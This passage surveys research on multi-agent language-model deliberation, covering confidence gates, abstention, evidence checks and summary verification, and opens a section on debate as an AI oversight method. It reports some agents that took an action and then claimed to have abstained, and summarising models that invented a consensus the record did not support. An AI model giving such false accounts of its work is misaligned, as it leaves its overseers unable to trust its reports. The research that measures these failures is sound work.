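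In both studies, the first agent saw everything the others saw. In the supplier example, a confident guesser that answered first could cancel the discussion before anyone consulted the agent with the audit report. If agents hold different documents, the decision to hold a discussion should depend on private answers from all of them.

The program can still hand the question to a person after a discussion has begun. In *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds*, Wang, Xie and colleagues describe a program that makes this choice after every round. It finds past discussions that reached a similar state and uses them to calculate a cautious lower limit on the chance that the current answer is right. It acts on the answer only if that limit exceeds the user's threshold. The program handled up to 84% of questions without a person, with up to 96% accuracy on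 those, and it deferred on the most difficult question sets. Simple thresholds tuned separately for each task could match this accuracy, but this method lets a user set a limit on wrong actions in advance. That limit is guaranteed only if past discussions resemble new ones closely enough.

### How accurate a gate must be

A gate that selects which agents vote can wrongly exclude the informed agent or admit guessers. In the supplier example, suppose the gate admits the informed agent with probability a and each of the four guessers with probability b. These decisions are independent of one another and of whether the agents are right. If the vote is tied or the gate admits nobody, a coin flip determines the answer.

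If the gate excludes the informed agent, the group is right half the time. If it admits that agent, the group is right 90% of the time with no guessers, 70% with one or two, and 65% with three or four. When b is 20%, these three cases have probabilities of 41.0%, 56.3% and 2.7%, which gives an average of 78.1%. The group's overall accuracy is therefore

0.781a + 0.5(1 − a).

If the gate admits the informed agent 80% of the time, accuracy is 72.4%, compared with 65% when everyone votes without a gate. If it admits that agent only half the time, accuracy falls to 64.0%. The gate improves accuracy only if it admits the informed agent more than 53.5% of the time.

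| Chance of admitting each guesser | Accuracy if a is 80% | Accuracy if a is 50% | Break-even value of a |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 82.0% | 70.0% | 37.5% |
| 20% | 72.4% | 64.0% | 53.5% |
| 50% | 65.8% | 59.8% | 76.2% |
| 100% | 62.0% | 57.5% | 100% |

A gate that lets half of the guessers speak is almost useless, even if it lets the informed agent speak 80% of the time. Even a gate that excludes every guesser does harm if it also excludes the informed agent too often.

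Tossing a coin when the gate admits nobody is wasteful. When a is 50% and b is 20%, this happens on about a fifth of questions. If all five agents voted in those cases instead, accuracy would rise from 64.0% to 67.1%, which is better than having no gate, and the break-even point would fall to 40%. A designer who is unsure of a gate should therefore start with this fallback rule, which requires no extra resources.

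A higher threshold excludes more guessers but also excludes the informed agent more often, so the gate can work only if informed agents and guessers have clearly different scores.

### Weighting answers by confidence

Instead of excluding agents, a designer can let confident ones count for more during the discussion. The martingale result, under which discussion leaves average accuracy unchanged, assumes that every answer adds one to an agent's counts. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, showed in January 2026 how confidence can produce an upward drift. In their version, an answer given with confidence w adds w to the count. If p is the chance that an answer is right, the important quantity is the share of total confidence that goes to right answers,

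ρ = E[w × (1 if right, 0 if wrong)] / E[w].

Beliefs tend to move towards the right answer if ρ is greater than p. In the earlier martingale example, the three agents had counts of 3 and 2 and were each right 60% of the time. If their confidence is 0.8 when they are right and 0.4 when they are wrong, ρ is 0.48/0.64, or 75%, and after one exchange each agent's average chance of being right rises to 63.8%. If the two confidence levels were swapped, it would fall to 56.1%. When confidence in right answers is erratic, beliefs may not tend towards the right answer if ρ is only very slightly greater than p.

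Zhu and colleagues trained two small models to report useful confidence. They first used 5,000 examples whose target confidence depended on how consistently the model answered when asked repeatedly. They then applied reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its outputs, to 10,000 harder questions. Up to a scaling factor, the reward was log w for a right answer and log(1 − w) for a wrong one, where w is the model's reported confidence. Before scaling, the penalty for a wrong answer is 2.30 at a confidence of 0.9 but only 0.69 at 0.5. In a further stage, the models read other agents' answers and confidence scores before revising their own, and were rewarded for both accuracy and calibration, the match between confidence and the actual chance of being right.

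At first, the agents learned to ignore one another and output only an answer. The researchers responded by rewarding phrases such as "I agree" and "skeptical", which encourages agents to sound engaged but may not make them weigh the arguments.

Training made the scores more informative. The chance that a randomly chosen right answer scored higher than a randomly chosen wrong one rose from 58% to 75% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 64% to 76% for Llama-3.1-8B. The next table shows accuracy averaged over six question sets, with five agents and five rounds. For the "varied" rows, a program sampled ten first answers and kept the five that differed most from one another.

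| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Vote without discussion | 74.3% | 68.5% |
| Ordinary discussion | 70.3% | 66.7% |
| Discussion with confidence training | 75.5% | 70.9% |
| Varied first answers, confidence training | 76.0% | 70.8% |
| Varied first answers, training without a confidence reward | 74.0% | 70.0% |

Discussion did worse than a vote before confidence training and slightly better after it. But the vote came from untrained models, so this comparison includes any general benefit of training. The last two rows are a fairer test of confidence itself, and they differ by about 2 points for Qwen and 1 for Llama.

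Confidence scores can also help without retraining the agents. In *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression* (Lin and Hooi, 2025), two agents discussed a question while stating their confidence, which a program had corrected using a separate set of questions. The more confident agent's answer won. With GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-70B, accuracy on MMLU questions rose from 78.3% without scores to 83.3% with one of the methods. Part of this gain arose because, without scores, a coin flip settled every disagreement. Llama alone scored 82.0%, so the group barely beat it. However, Llama's own final answers were right 76.7% of the time after ordinary discussion and 83.4% after discussion with scores. The scores thus appear to have helped the stronger agent resist the weaker one's mistakes.

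The program may also need a confidence score for the group's answer. If two agents independently give the same answer to a two-option question, each with 80% confidence, adding their log-odds gives a combined confidence of 94%. Agents that have read each other's reasoning are not independent, so *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems* (Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio, 2026) multiplies the summed log-odds by a discount estimated from test questions. A discount of 0.7 lowers the 94% to 87%. The discount made the reported confidence more accurate but never changed which answer won, so it can help a user notice weak agreement but does not make the group right more often.

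### Whether agents abstain at the right time

An agent that abstains decides for itself not to speak. The swing voter's curse implies that voters who know nothing should do the same. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that models' stated confidence helped predict whether they would abstain from factual questions, even after controlling for another, calibrated measure of confidence. Abstention therefore has the same weaknesses as confidence, and it also requires agents to notice that they lack knowledge and act on it.

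*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents abstain when they should, using 263 pairs of tasks in simulated workplaces. In each pair, one task was sound and the other had a single change that made it wrong to proceed, such as a missing detail or two contradictory records. An agent scored only if it completed the sound task and explicitly declined or asked for clarification on the altered one, so an agent that always acted or always refused scored zero.

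The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed both the sound version of a task and the flawed version, which called for abstention, in 59.5% of pairs. On average, models passed 80.6% of the sound versions and 59.1% of the flawed ones. Passing the sound version did not make a model more likely to abstain on the flawed one (average correlation −0.10). A designer therefore cannot assume that the most capable agent will also best judge when to stay silent, and newer models need the same test.

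The kind of problem mattered more than when it appeared. Models handled 67% of pairs correctly when the problem was a missing tool but only 28% when it was conflicting evidence. For problems that appeared during the work, 74% of the failures occurred after the agent had seen the warning sign in a tool's output.

Agents also failed in ways that would cause a program to miscount votes. On tasks that called for abstention, they proceeded without objection 19.7% of the time. In another 17.8% of cases they took no harmful action but did not say they were abstaining, and in 2.6% they acted and then claimed to have abstained. The program should require an explicit "insufficient evidence" response and, where agents can take actions, check the record of their actions.

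An abstention is more useful if it explains what is missing. In *EARS* (2026), Xie, Lu and colleagues trained specialised agents in an online shopping company's assistant to return one of four reasons to the agent that coordinates them:

| Reason | What the coordinator can do |
|---|---|
| The request has several possible meanings | Ask the user which one is intended |
| The request is clear but lacks necessary information | Obtain the missing information |
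| The agent does not have the required ability | Use a fallback or explain the limit |
| Another agent should handle the request | Send it to that agent |

People first labelled 1,202 requests. The researchers used these to refine the instructions for several judge models, which then labelled records of real use. An abstention was added to the training data only if the judges agreed on the reason for it. The final set had 13,853 examples, of which 1,086 called for abstention. The researchers included many answerable requests to keep the agents from learning to abstain too often.

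The share of acceptable responses rose from 68.5% to 78.9%. Only 476 of the 4,000 test requests (11.9%) called for abstention, so better abstention could explain the whole 10.4-point gain only if the agents had gone from failing almost all of these requests to handling almost all of them. Some of the improvement probably came from better answers to ordinary requests. Another language model judged whether responses were correct, and it agreed with human experts 88.3% of the time.

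In the supplier example, a guesser trained this way would state that it lacks the audit report, and the coordinator could then give it a copy. Sharing the report may be better than only excluding the guesser's vote if the hard part of the question is interpreting the report.

The voting rule also needs a way to handle cases where few agents vote. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) recommends passing the question on for review if two of three agents abstain and the third votes yes. This makes sense when all three had the same evidence, since the lone voter may be overconfident. But the group is at its most accurate when the four guessers abstain and the agent with the audit report votes. The program should check which documents each agent received before it treats a single vote as a warning.

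### How confidence can mislead a gate

The most common problem is that agents report high confidence even when they are wrong. Across 24,500 first answers from GPT-4o agents, Hao and colleagues found that stated confidence averaged 99.5 out of 100 for right answers and 97.2 for wrong ones. Scores calculated from the model's probabilities were slightly further apart, at 91.7 and 87.1, but still varied too much to separate right answers from wrong ones reliably. The small models tested by Bertalanič and Fortuna gave the maximum score of 100 in 79% to 96% of cases, depending on the model, and a threshold can't separate answers with the same score.

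Missing evidence often does little to lower confidence. In *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026), cutting the number of video frames from 18 to 6 changed a model's confidence by less than 6%. It is more informative to compare confidence with the model's accuracy on the remaining frames than with the number of frames removed, because six frames may be enough to answer the question.

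A gate can also exclude informed agents that are unsure. In the connector example from Chu and Shen, neither agent alone can be more than 50% confident, so any threshold above 50% excludes both, even if their scores are perfectly calibrated, although together they could settle the question. Hidden profiles have the same structure, and an agent may even be confident in the wrong option while holding a decisive fact. A confidence gate should therefore control votes and opinions but let every agent state its private facts. Muting uncertain agents that disagree adds to the problem described by Mansuri and colleagues, whose groups gained less from discussion when agents withheld dissent.

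Confidence can also become less informative as agents talk. In all six of Bertalanič and Fortuna's combinations of model and question set, the difference in confidence between right and wrong agents was smaller after discussion than after agents revised their answers alone. For Qwen on difficult multiple-choice questions, the difference was 1.4 points after discussion and 4.2 after revising alone. In five of the six cases, average confidence was only slightly higher with discussion, and reading unrelated reasoning usually raised it at least as much. These results are therefore better evidence that discussion makes confidence less useful for telling right agents from wrong ones than that agreement raises confidence. Accepting a revised answer whenever the agent has become more confident would still be risky, since an agent that guessed and then read four matching guesses has learned nothing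 about the question.

Using confidence scores from before the discussion avoids this effect, but those scores may still not be useful. In Ji's panel, second-round confidence had a correlation of 0.69 with first-round confidence but only 0.10 with being right. Answers with confidence between 0.6 and 0.7 were right 62.9% of the time, compared with about 58% at 0.9 or above. The second-round scores were slightly better than the first-round scores at separating right answers from wrong ones, so designers should measure both.

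### Testing calibration with the evidence removed

Ordinary calibration tests can miss the failure that matters most for a gate, which is an agent reporting the same confidence whether or not it is informed. Suppose an agent has the audit report for half of its questions, and is right 90% of the time with it and 50% without it. If the agent always reports 70% confidence, it is perfectly calibrated on average, but the gate can't use that confidence to identify the questions for which the agent has the report.

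Li, Shung and Stadie (2026), in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, addressed this by giving models the same question with different amounts of evidence. For each version, they asked the model whether it had enough information to answer and read its confidence from the probabilities of the two replies, "answer" and "seek more". They also had the model answer each version ten times and compared its confidence with the share of correct answers. The table shows one medical case, a newborn with a blocked bowel, before and after they trained Qwen3.5-9B to predict its own success.

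| Evidence shown | Right answers | Confidence before training | Confidence after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| History only | 20% | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| History and X-ray | 40% | 0.99 | 0.51 |
| History, X-ray and biopsy | 100% | 1.00 | 0.97 |

In another test, questions required facts from three paragraphs in sequence. When given only the first two, the untrained model had a confidence of 0.71 but was right 6% of the time. Training lowered that confidence to 0.16. The researchers replaced missing paragraphs with related but unhelpful text so that the model couldn't base its confidence on the number of paragraphs.

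They also measured the correlation between changes in confidence and changes in the success rate when they added evidence to a question. On the three-paragraph questions, training raised this correlation from 0.27 to 0.72 for Qwen3.8-27B. Training only on questions with complete evidence worked less well, because the model learned which questions were difficult but not how to recognise missing evidence. A trained 27-billion-parameter model also predicted the success of a different model, Kimi K2.6, about as well as Kimi predicted its own after the same training, so one model could estimate confidence for every agent in a group.

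A designer can use the same approach to test a gate before relying on it. Each agent answers questions with known answers under three conditions: with its document, without it, and with an irrelevant document of similar length. The agent gives its confidence before each answer, and the designer chooses a threshold. The share of scores above the threshold with the right document estimates a, the chance that the gate admits an informed agent. The share above it in the other two conditions estimates b. With 100 questions in each condition, an estimate near 80% or 20% has a margin of error of about 8 points. The designer can then use both rates in the earlier calculation, and should confirm the threshold on new questions.

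To test whether agreement inflates confidence, the designer can withhold an agent's document, record its confidence, show it several matching guesses, and ask for its confidence again. The test should include both right and wrong guesses. If confidence rises equally in both cases, the gate should use only the scores agents gave before reading one another's answers.

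## Deciding who speaks by the evidence they hold

An agent may report high confidence without having seen the relevant document, so a program can check the evidence instead of relying on that report. The program can check which documents an agent holds before the agent speaks, compare each claim made in the discussion with the source the agent cites, and compare each sentence of a model's written conclusion with the record.

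### Giving each agent different documents

The program that runs a group usually decides what each agent reads, so it can turn uninformed agents into informed ones instead of silencing them. Li, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*, do this with InfoDelphi, a system in which three agents forecast whether an event will happen. Each question comes with up to 20 documents, and the program proceeds as follows:

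1. It ranks the documents with BM25, a standard formula that scores a text by how often the question's words appear in it and gives rare words more weight.
2. It gives the top half to every agent and deals out the rest like playing cards, so that each agent has a few documents nobody else has.
3. Each agent makes a forecast and writes an argument that names the document behind every claim.
4. The other agents receive the argument and the full text of the cited documents, but not the forecast.
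5. Each agent revises its forecast once. The program averages the three and moves the result part of the way towards 30%, because the model tended to overestimate the chance of a "yes".

Li and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where "yes" counts as 1 and "no" as 0. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, so lower is better. InfoDelphi scored 0.1575 on 250 questions from the prediction market Polymarket and 0.2006 on 231 questions from the FutureX test set. The best of the nine other methods was an ordinary debate in which the agents read every document and saw each other's forecasts. InfoDelphi's scores were 13.2% and 17.6% better, and it used about 20% fewer input tokens.

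Part of this lead comes from the final adjustment. When Li and colleagues applied it to the ordinary debate as well, InfoDelphi's lead on Polymarket shrank to 4.5%. The nine other methods were also weak. Always forecasting 23.2%, the share of Polymarket questions that resolved to "yes", would have scored 0.1782 and beaten all of them.

To find the source of the gains, Li and colleagues removed one feature at a time. On Polymarket, assigning documents to agents at random or skipping the exchange of arguments made no significant difference. Giving every agent all the documents made a significant difference, but the agents in that comparison also saw each other's forecasts. A further comparison separates these two changes. The table gives Brier scores before the final adjustment.

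| What agents read and exchange | Polymarket | FutureX |
|---|---|---|
| Same documents, forecasts visible | 0.1815 | 0.2433 |
| Same documents, forecasts hidden | 0.1649 | 0.2426 |
| Some private documents, forecasts hidden | 0.1647 | 0.2212 |

Hiding the forecasts produced nearly all of the improvement on Polymarket, while private documents produced nearly all of it on FutureX. Li and colleagues' conclusion that private evidence drives the gains therefore holds only for FutureX. Hiding the forecasts is easier, so a designer should try that first.

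Li and colleagues argue that private documents help by making the agents' errors less alike. Suppose that an agent's error is a weighted average of an error from the shared documents, with weight w and variance σₛ², and an independent error from its private ones, with weight 1 − w and variance σₚ². The correlation between two agents' errors is then

w²σₛ² / (w²σₛ² + (1 − w)²σₚ²).

This equals 1 when everything is shared and falls as w falls. But a lower correlation alone can't explain why splitting the documents beats sharing them all. Suppose each document adds an independent error of the same size, and each of three agents averages over ten shared documents and three private ones. Their errors have a correlation of 0.77, and the variance of their average forecast is 0.065 times that of a single document. If all three had read all 19 documents, the variance would be lower, at 0.053 times.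 Splitting can therefore help only because models read imperfectly. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, agents with identical documents all fixed on the same misleading one, while splitting the documents left one agent with an independent view.

Splitting the documents can also create a hidden profile where there was none. Sending cited documents to the whole group reduces this risk, but an agent may never cite a document that only it holds if the document seems unimportant to it, like the report about the river in the evacuation task.

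### What a panel gains from a single source

Agents that all read the same source could still help one another by drawing an inference that none of them had made at first, which Ji calls evidence expansion. They could also merely change how much support they demand before accepting a claim, which Ji calls recalibration. Ji looked for signs of each in the panel of skeptic, advocate and domain expert. A panel that becomes stricter will reject more unsupported claims but also more supported ones. The table shows how the panel differed from a single model, in percentage points.

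| Question set | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims rejected | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| VitaminC | +18.0 | −1.1 | +8.5 |
| RAGTruth | −6.7 | +10.7 | +2.0 |
| Composed | +3.6 | +0.3 | +2.0 |
| HaluEval | +2.4 | −1.3 | +0.5 |
| WiCE | −8.0 | +4.1 | −2.0 |
| SciFact | −7.1 | −1.7 | −4.4 |

In four of the six sets, one rate rose while the other fell, as expected from a shifted threshold. On VitaminC, however, the panel's gain in one rate was so much larger than its loss in the other that it may actually have judged better.

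The discussion may not have caused the gain, though, because the single model was GPT-5 mini and the panel ran on GPT-5.5 Chat. When Ji compared the panel with a reasoning model instead, its 8.5-point gain on VitaminC became a 1.3-point loss. The lack of new content in the panel's second round is better evidence for recalibration, since it doesn't depend on the choice of single model. A designer whose agents all share one source should compare the panel with one agent on the same model, told to be stricter or more lenient. If that agent does as well, the designer can move the threshold without the panel's extra computation.

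### Choosing the next speaker

In some groups, agents must ask for a turn. *AI Multi-Agent Interoperability Extension for Managing Multiparty Conversations* (Gosmar, Coin and colleagues, 2024) proposes rules for conversations among agents from different developers. An agent that wants to speak sends a request, which can state its reason and urgency. A convener decides who may speak and can withdraw that permission, and a floor manager, which only routes messages, enforces the decision. This prevents agents from talking over one another and gives each a fair chance to contribute.

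Floor control sets the order of speakers but doesn't check what they know. Gosmar and colleagues let the designer choose the convener's criteria, and a request to speak doesn't have to show that the agent holds evidence. An agent that is guessing could call its contribution urgent and speak before the agent with the audit report. A designer could improve on this by requiring each request to name the document the agent intends to cite.

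*Consilience* presents a controller that chooses speakers according to the state of the discussion. After every message, each agent reports how probable it finds each option. The controller uses these reports to measure the group's uncertainty and disagreement, and scores whether the latest message repeated something or added a relevant fact. In the simplest version, fixed rules then select a request and a speaker.

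| State of the discussion | Request | Speaker |
|---|---|---|
| The group is confident, but the latest message added little evidence | Challenge the leading answer | The agent whose view differs most from the group's |
| The agents disagree strongly | Explain the evidence behind the disagreement | The agent whose view differs most from the group's |
| Messages are repetitive or uninformative | State one relevant fact that nobody has shared | The agent that has spoken least |
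| None of these | Give concise facts that distinguish the options | The agent that has spoken least |

If the four guessers in the supplier example favour B and the agent with the report favours A, the first two rules choose the agent with the report to speak. The other two could just as easily choose a guesser. Speaking little is only an indirect sign that an agent holds unshared facts, so the agent must be free to reply that it has none.

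Before carrying out a request, the program generates the message that each of the four possible requests would produce and asks every agent how that message would change its view. It then scores the results, penalizing uncertainty, disagreement, repetition, length and premature consensus. The proposed request goes ahead only if its score is within a set limit of the best one. The limit is calculated from earlier discussions and guarantees that proposals meet this standard at a chosen rate, such as 90% of the time, provided that new discussions resemble the earlier ones.

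The guarantee applies to the score, not the group's answer. With four agents, it also increases each turn from 1 trial message and 4 reports to 4 trial messages and 16 reports. Once the program has tried all four requests, it could carry out the best one, so the guarantee adds little in practice.

On hidden profile tasks with 12 models, Consilience was more accurate than fixed or unstructured discussion and communicated more efficiently. It sometimes did better than a baseline in which every agent saw all the evidence. These results support steering the discussion towards unshared facts, though they don't show that the guarantee is necessary.

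### Checking claims during the discussion

A program can let everyone speak but admit only arguments with good evidence. Chang and Chang (2025), in *Multi-Agent Collaborative Intelligence*, built a system called MACI in which two agents debate and a moderator scores each argument twice. A language model from a different family judges the reasoning. For the evidence, the program converts the cited passages into vectors, lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and calculates

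q = cos(ē, θ),

where ē is the average of the passages' vectors and θ is a reference vector for evidence relevant to the task. The moderator admits the argument only if both scores reach their thresholds. When further rounds stop reducing the group's uncertainty, the program raises the thresholds and tells the agents to be less combative. Chang and Chang call these two controls the information dial and the behaviour dial.

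In a test of 1,500 cases, MACI identified the correct disease from a list of symptoms 77.8% of the time. It was 3.9 percentage points more accurate than a majority vote and generated 19% fewer tokens. Without the evidence threshold, its accuracy fell by 5.2 points, so it would probably have been less accurate than the vote. The test used GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and newer models may need the threshold less.

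Vector similarity mainly measures whether two texts are about the same thing. "Supplier A passed its safety audit" and "Supplier A failed its safety audit" have opposite implications but would probably receive similar scores. The rising threshold is also a problem because an agent may not realise that a private fact matters until it hears what the others know, and by then its argument has to meet a higher standard than the arguments that misled the group.

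*SMADE-IE* (Huang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) instead compares the support for rival claims. Its agents label names in a text, and may disagree on whether "Amazon" in a sentence is a company or a person. Each agent sets out its case in a format based on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's analysis of arguments: a claim, the evidence for it, the reason that evidence supports the claim, further backing and a possible rebuttal. A separate model scores how well the sentence and the label definitions support each case. Only the agents behind the two highest-scoring cases go on to attack each other's evidence and reasoning.

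The program keeps two counts for each claim, α for support and β for refutation, and the claim's credibility is α/(α + β). A claim that starts with counts of 4 and 1 has a credibility of 80%. An attack's strength, from 0 to 1, depends on how much better the text supports the attack than the point under attack. If attacks of strength 0.7 target both the claim's evidence and its reasoning in the first exchange, the program adds 0.7 to β and 0.3 to α, and credibility falls to 4.3/6, or 72%. Damaged points carry less weight in later exchanges, and repeated revision lowers their credibility further.

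Huang and colleagues report F1 gains of 3.8 to 14.5 points over the strongest alternatives on three kinds of task. F1 combines the share of extracted items that are correct with the share of correct items that the system finds. On two datasets, SMADE-IE used 80% to 85% fewer tokens than another multi-agent system. SMADE-IE also skips the debate for simple sentences, so these figures don't show how much the evidence scores contribute. All the agents in these tests read the same sentence. If the agents held different documents, keeping only the two best-supported claims could eliminate the right answer before anyone had shared the private facts that support it.

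### Blocking a conclusion without support

A careful discussion can still end in a misleading summary. Masłowski and Chudziak (2026), in *Towards Mitigating Fabricated Consensus*, simulated a crisis committee with a fixed budget and found that the model summarising its debates often reported a compromise that the record did not support. Their Active Provenance Gate checks the summary before publication:

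1. The program freezes the transcript, the retrieved documents and the agents' private notes into a closed body of sources.
2. One model writes a summary, and a stronger one checks whether each sentence follows from those sources.
3. If less than 95% of the sentences have support, the writer receives a list of the unsupported ones and tries again, within a limit of three tries.
4. If the summary still fails, the program publishes a report listing the unresolved claims and the sources that conflict.

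At this threshold, a summary of fewer than 20 sentences can't contain a single unsupported one.

Across 90 debates, rewriting raised the average share of supported sentences from 29% to 62% under severe conflict and from 18% to 59% under mild conflict. The gate still blocked 75% of the summaries under severe conflict and 60% under mild conflict. These rates are high partly because the prompts pressed for consensus and gave the writer no way to report that there was none. Designers should try allowing that answer, which needs only a change to the prompts, before adding a gate.

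The gate also needs a capable checker. When the small model that wrote the summaries also checked them, it approved unsafe compromises 85.6% of the time. A stronger checker rejected 63.3% of the summaries that hid irreconcilable disagreements.

Masłowski and Chudziak also showed 33 people an ordinary summary and the gate's output. For a deadlocked debate, 75.8% judged the gate's report more faithful to the evidence. Participants' trust in it averaged 3.27 out of 5, compared with 2.45 for the ordinary summary, which had invented a compromise. Most participants were students or graduates in technical subjects, so professional decision-makers under time pressure might react differently.

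For a group with uninformed agents, the main weakness of this gate is that it counts what the agents said as a source. If a guesser writes that supplier B is more reliable, the transcript supports that sentence. Masłowski and Chudziak acknowledge that the gate checks the conclusion against the record, not against reality. A designer can reduce the problem by counting only the documents as sources for facts and using the transcript only to check who held which opinion. Masłowski and Chudziak also warn that their measure is circular, because a language model decides which sentences have support and they have no human labels to check its decisions against.

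### Keeping agents apart until the end

*DarkForest* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2026) avoids many of these problems by not letting the agents talk to each other. Each agent answers alone, and a program groups matching answers and scores each group. A coordinator then reads the question and a short summary of the answers and scores, and gives the final answer. The program replaces that answer only when the scores strongly favour a different one.

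The score of an answer is

R × Σ αᵢ(0.5 + cᵢ)dᵢ,

summed over the agents that gave it. Here αᵢ is an agent's past accuracy, cᵢ its confidence, and dᵢ a discount for badly formatted output or for agents that tend to err together. R is how often this particular combination of supporters has been right.

In the supplier example, suppose that the informed agent chooses A and all four guessers choose B, with equal confidence and no discounts. The sum is proportional to 0.9 for A and 4 × 0.5 = 2 for B, because the formula gives each guesser a positive weight, while the log-odds rule gives it none. R corrects this. The informed agent is right 90% of the time when it disagrees with all four guessers, so the scores become 0.81 for A and 0.2 for B. But all four guessers oppose the informed agent on only one question in 16, so a hundred test questions would supply about six examples. For combinations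 with few examples, the program uses a default value.

On six sets of questions, from mathematics to law, DarkForest outperformed the strongest alternative by up to 30.7% and used up to 6.5 times fewer tokens than systems with heavy communication. It should work best when at least one agent can find the answer alone. In a hidden profile, often no agent can, so the agents would also need to submit their facts to the coordinator, similar to the written testimony in *When Truth Is Distributed*.

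### Making agents read before they act

Procedural rules can make sure that evidence reaches the agent that needs it, although they don't assess that evidence. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studies agents that serve different users and share something, such as a group food order or a clinic's calendar. Unlike a deliberating group, these agents have separate goals, but they too can fail to use what others tell them. In one test, the platform refused to place an order until the agent had read its messages. According to a November 2026 summary of the study, this rescued more failed orders than rerunning them did. Rerunning is a good control because some orders fail by chance.

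An agent that reads a message may not act on it. In the clinic, urgent patients needed appointments before a deadline, and the facts about a patient were sometimes split across several calls to different agents. When agents running on Claude Opus 5 failed to book a patient whose facts were split this way in time, some agent eventually had all the facts in 80% of cases, and the agent handling the booking had them in 57%.

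Paliskara and colleagues then told the agents to book urgent patients for the same day, to act on information from other callers, and to finish the booking before ending the call. Across all the clinic scenarios, the success rate rose from 70.5% to 95.3%, compared with 84.3% for a single agent that handled every caller. Restricting who may speak would not have solved this problem, because the agents already had much of the information.

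Direct messages even seemed to lower the success rate. Opus 5 agents that could not message each other succeeded 81.0% of the time, compared with 69.5% for those that could. Both groups could read shared patient notes, so a common written record may be a better way to share facts than conversation.

### True sources that prove nothing

A guesser might support supplier B by citing a press release about B's new warehouse. The document exists, the quotation is accurate and the text names the supplier, so the citation passes a check for support and may score well for relevance. But good and bad suppliers both open warehouses. If the press release is equally likely whichever supplier is better, it should not change the odds that B is better.

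A stricter check would measure whether a source affects the answer. The program could give a fresh agent all the stated facts and record the probability it assigns to each supplier, then repeat this with another fresh agent, leaving out the press release. If the probabilities stay the same, the source probably has no bearing on the choice. The other facts must remain, because in the connector example neither agent's fact changes anything by itself. Sources that state the same fact must be removed together, or each will seem unnecessary. This check is an untested suggestion, and it requires at least one extra call per source.

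### The critic without facts

Evidence gates can also silence an agent that has no documents but is right. Suppose the agent with the audit report recommends A because A had fewer late deliveries, and one of the guessers points out that A also had far fewer orders. The guesser is still uninformed and has added no fact about either supplier, but it has found a mistake, as agents without private evidence sometimes did in Du and colleagues' arithmetic groups.

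InfoDelphi's prompt requires a document behind every claim, which leaves little room for an objection that cites none. MACI calculates its evidence score from cited passages, so such an objection has nothing to score. SMADE-IE leaves more room, because an agent can attack the link between evidence and claim. Agents in Consilience are explicitly asked to challenge unsupported assumptions, but the program penalises uncertainty, and a valid objection often makes the group less certain. Whether the objection still improves the overall score depends on how heavily the designer penalises premature consensus.

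One solution would be to let agents without evidence ask questions but not vote. Each question would have to quote the claim or step it concerns and could not recommend an answer. The agent that made the claim would reply from its documents. The guesser could then ask how many orders each supplier had filled, but its preference for B would not count. None of the studies above tests this proposal. The closest evidence comes from Paliskara and colleagues' experiment with a shared computing budget, where adding a lead agent with no jobs of its own improved the results of Claude teams, even when it could only advise. But that agent set priorities and did not look for mistakes.

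Questions could also do harm, since agents often abandon right answers when asked to reconsider. The informed agent in the supplier example is wrong 10% of the time. If questions lead it to correct half of those errors, accuracy rises by 5 points, but the gain disappears if they also lead it to abandon 5.6% of its right answers. A fair test would compare silence, questions only, and full participation, using some cases with a mistake planted in the informed agent's reasoning and others where that reasoning is sound.

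### Comparing the gates

The measured effects in the table come from different tasks and can't be ranked against one another.

| Gate | What it checks or controls | Cost | Measured effect | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfoDelphi | Which documents each agent receives | About 20% fewer input tokens than ordinary debate | Brier scores 13.2% and 17.6% better, partly from a final adjustment | Nobody cites the decisive private document |
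| Floor control | Who may speak, based on stated reason and urgency | A convener and a floor manager | No test of accuracy | An urgent guess goes first |
| Consilience | Who disagrees most or has spoken least | Trial of every possible request at each turn | More accurate than fixed or unstructured discussion on hidden profiles | The turn goes to an agent with nothing to add |
| MACI | Topic of the cited passages and quality of the reasoning | A judge model scores every argument | Removing the evidence threshold cost 5.2 points | A passage on the right topic does not support the claim |
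| SMADE-IE | How well the text supports rival claims | A scoring model and several attacks per conflict | F1 3.8 to 14.5 points higher for the whole system | The right claim is not among the first two |
| Active Provenance Gate | Whether each sentence of the conclusion follows from the record | A strong checker and up to three tries | Supported sentences rose from 18–29% to 59–62%, and 60–75% of summaries were blocked | A guess in the transcript counts as a source |
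| DarkForest | Past reliability of the agents behind each answer | Test questions with known answers | Up to 30.7% better, with up to 6.5 times fewer tokens | No agent can find the answer alone |
| Reading before acting | Whether the agent has opened its messages | One rule on the platform | Rescued more failed orders than rerunning them | The agent reads a fact and ignores it |
| Questions without votes (proposal) | Whether a question quotes the claim it concerns | One question and one reply at a time | Untested | The informed agent abandons a right answer |

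## Applying the findings to debate as a method of AI oversight

A gate helps a group reach its own answer, but in oversight, someone outside the group has to decide whether to accept an answer from AI systems that may know more or reason better than that person does. If the company in the supplier example bought advice from such a system, its manager could not check the advice by redoing the work. Oversight debate is one proposal for this situation, in which two AI debaters argue against each other and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, picks the winner.

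### The debate game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sets out the rules of debate. Two debaters see a question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and a judge decides which debater gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, and developers train both debaters to win it.

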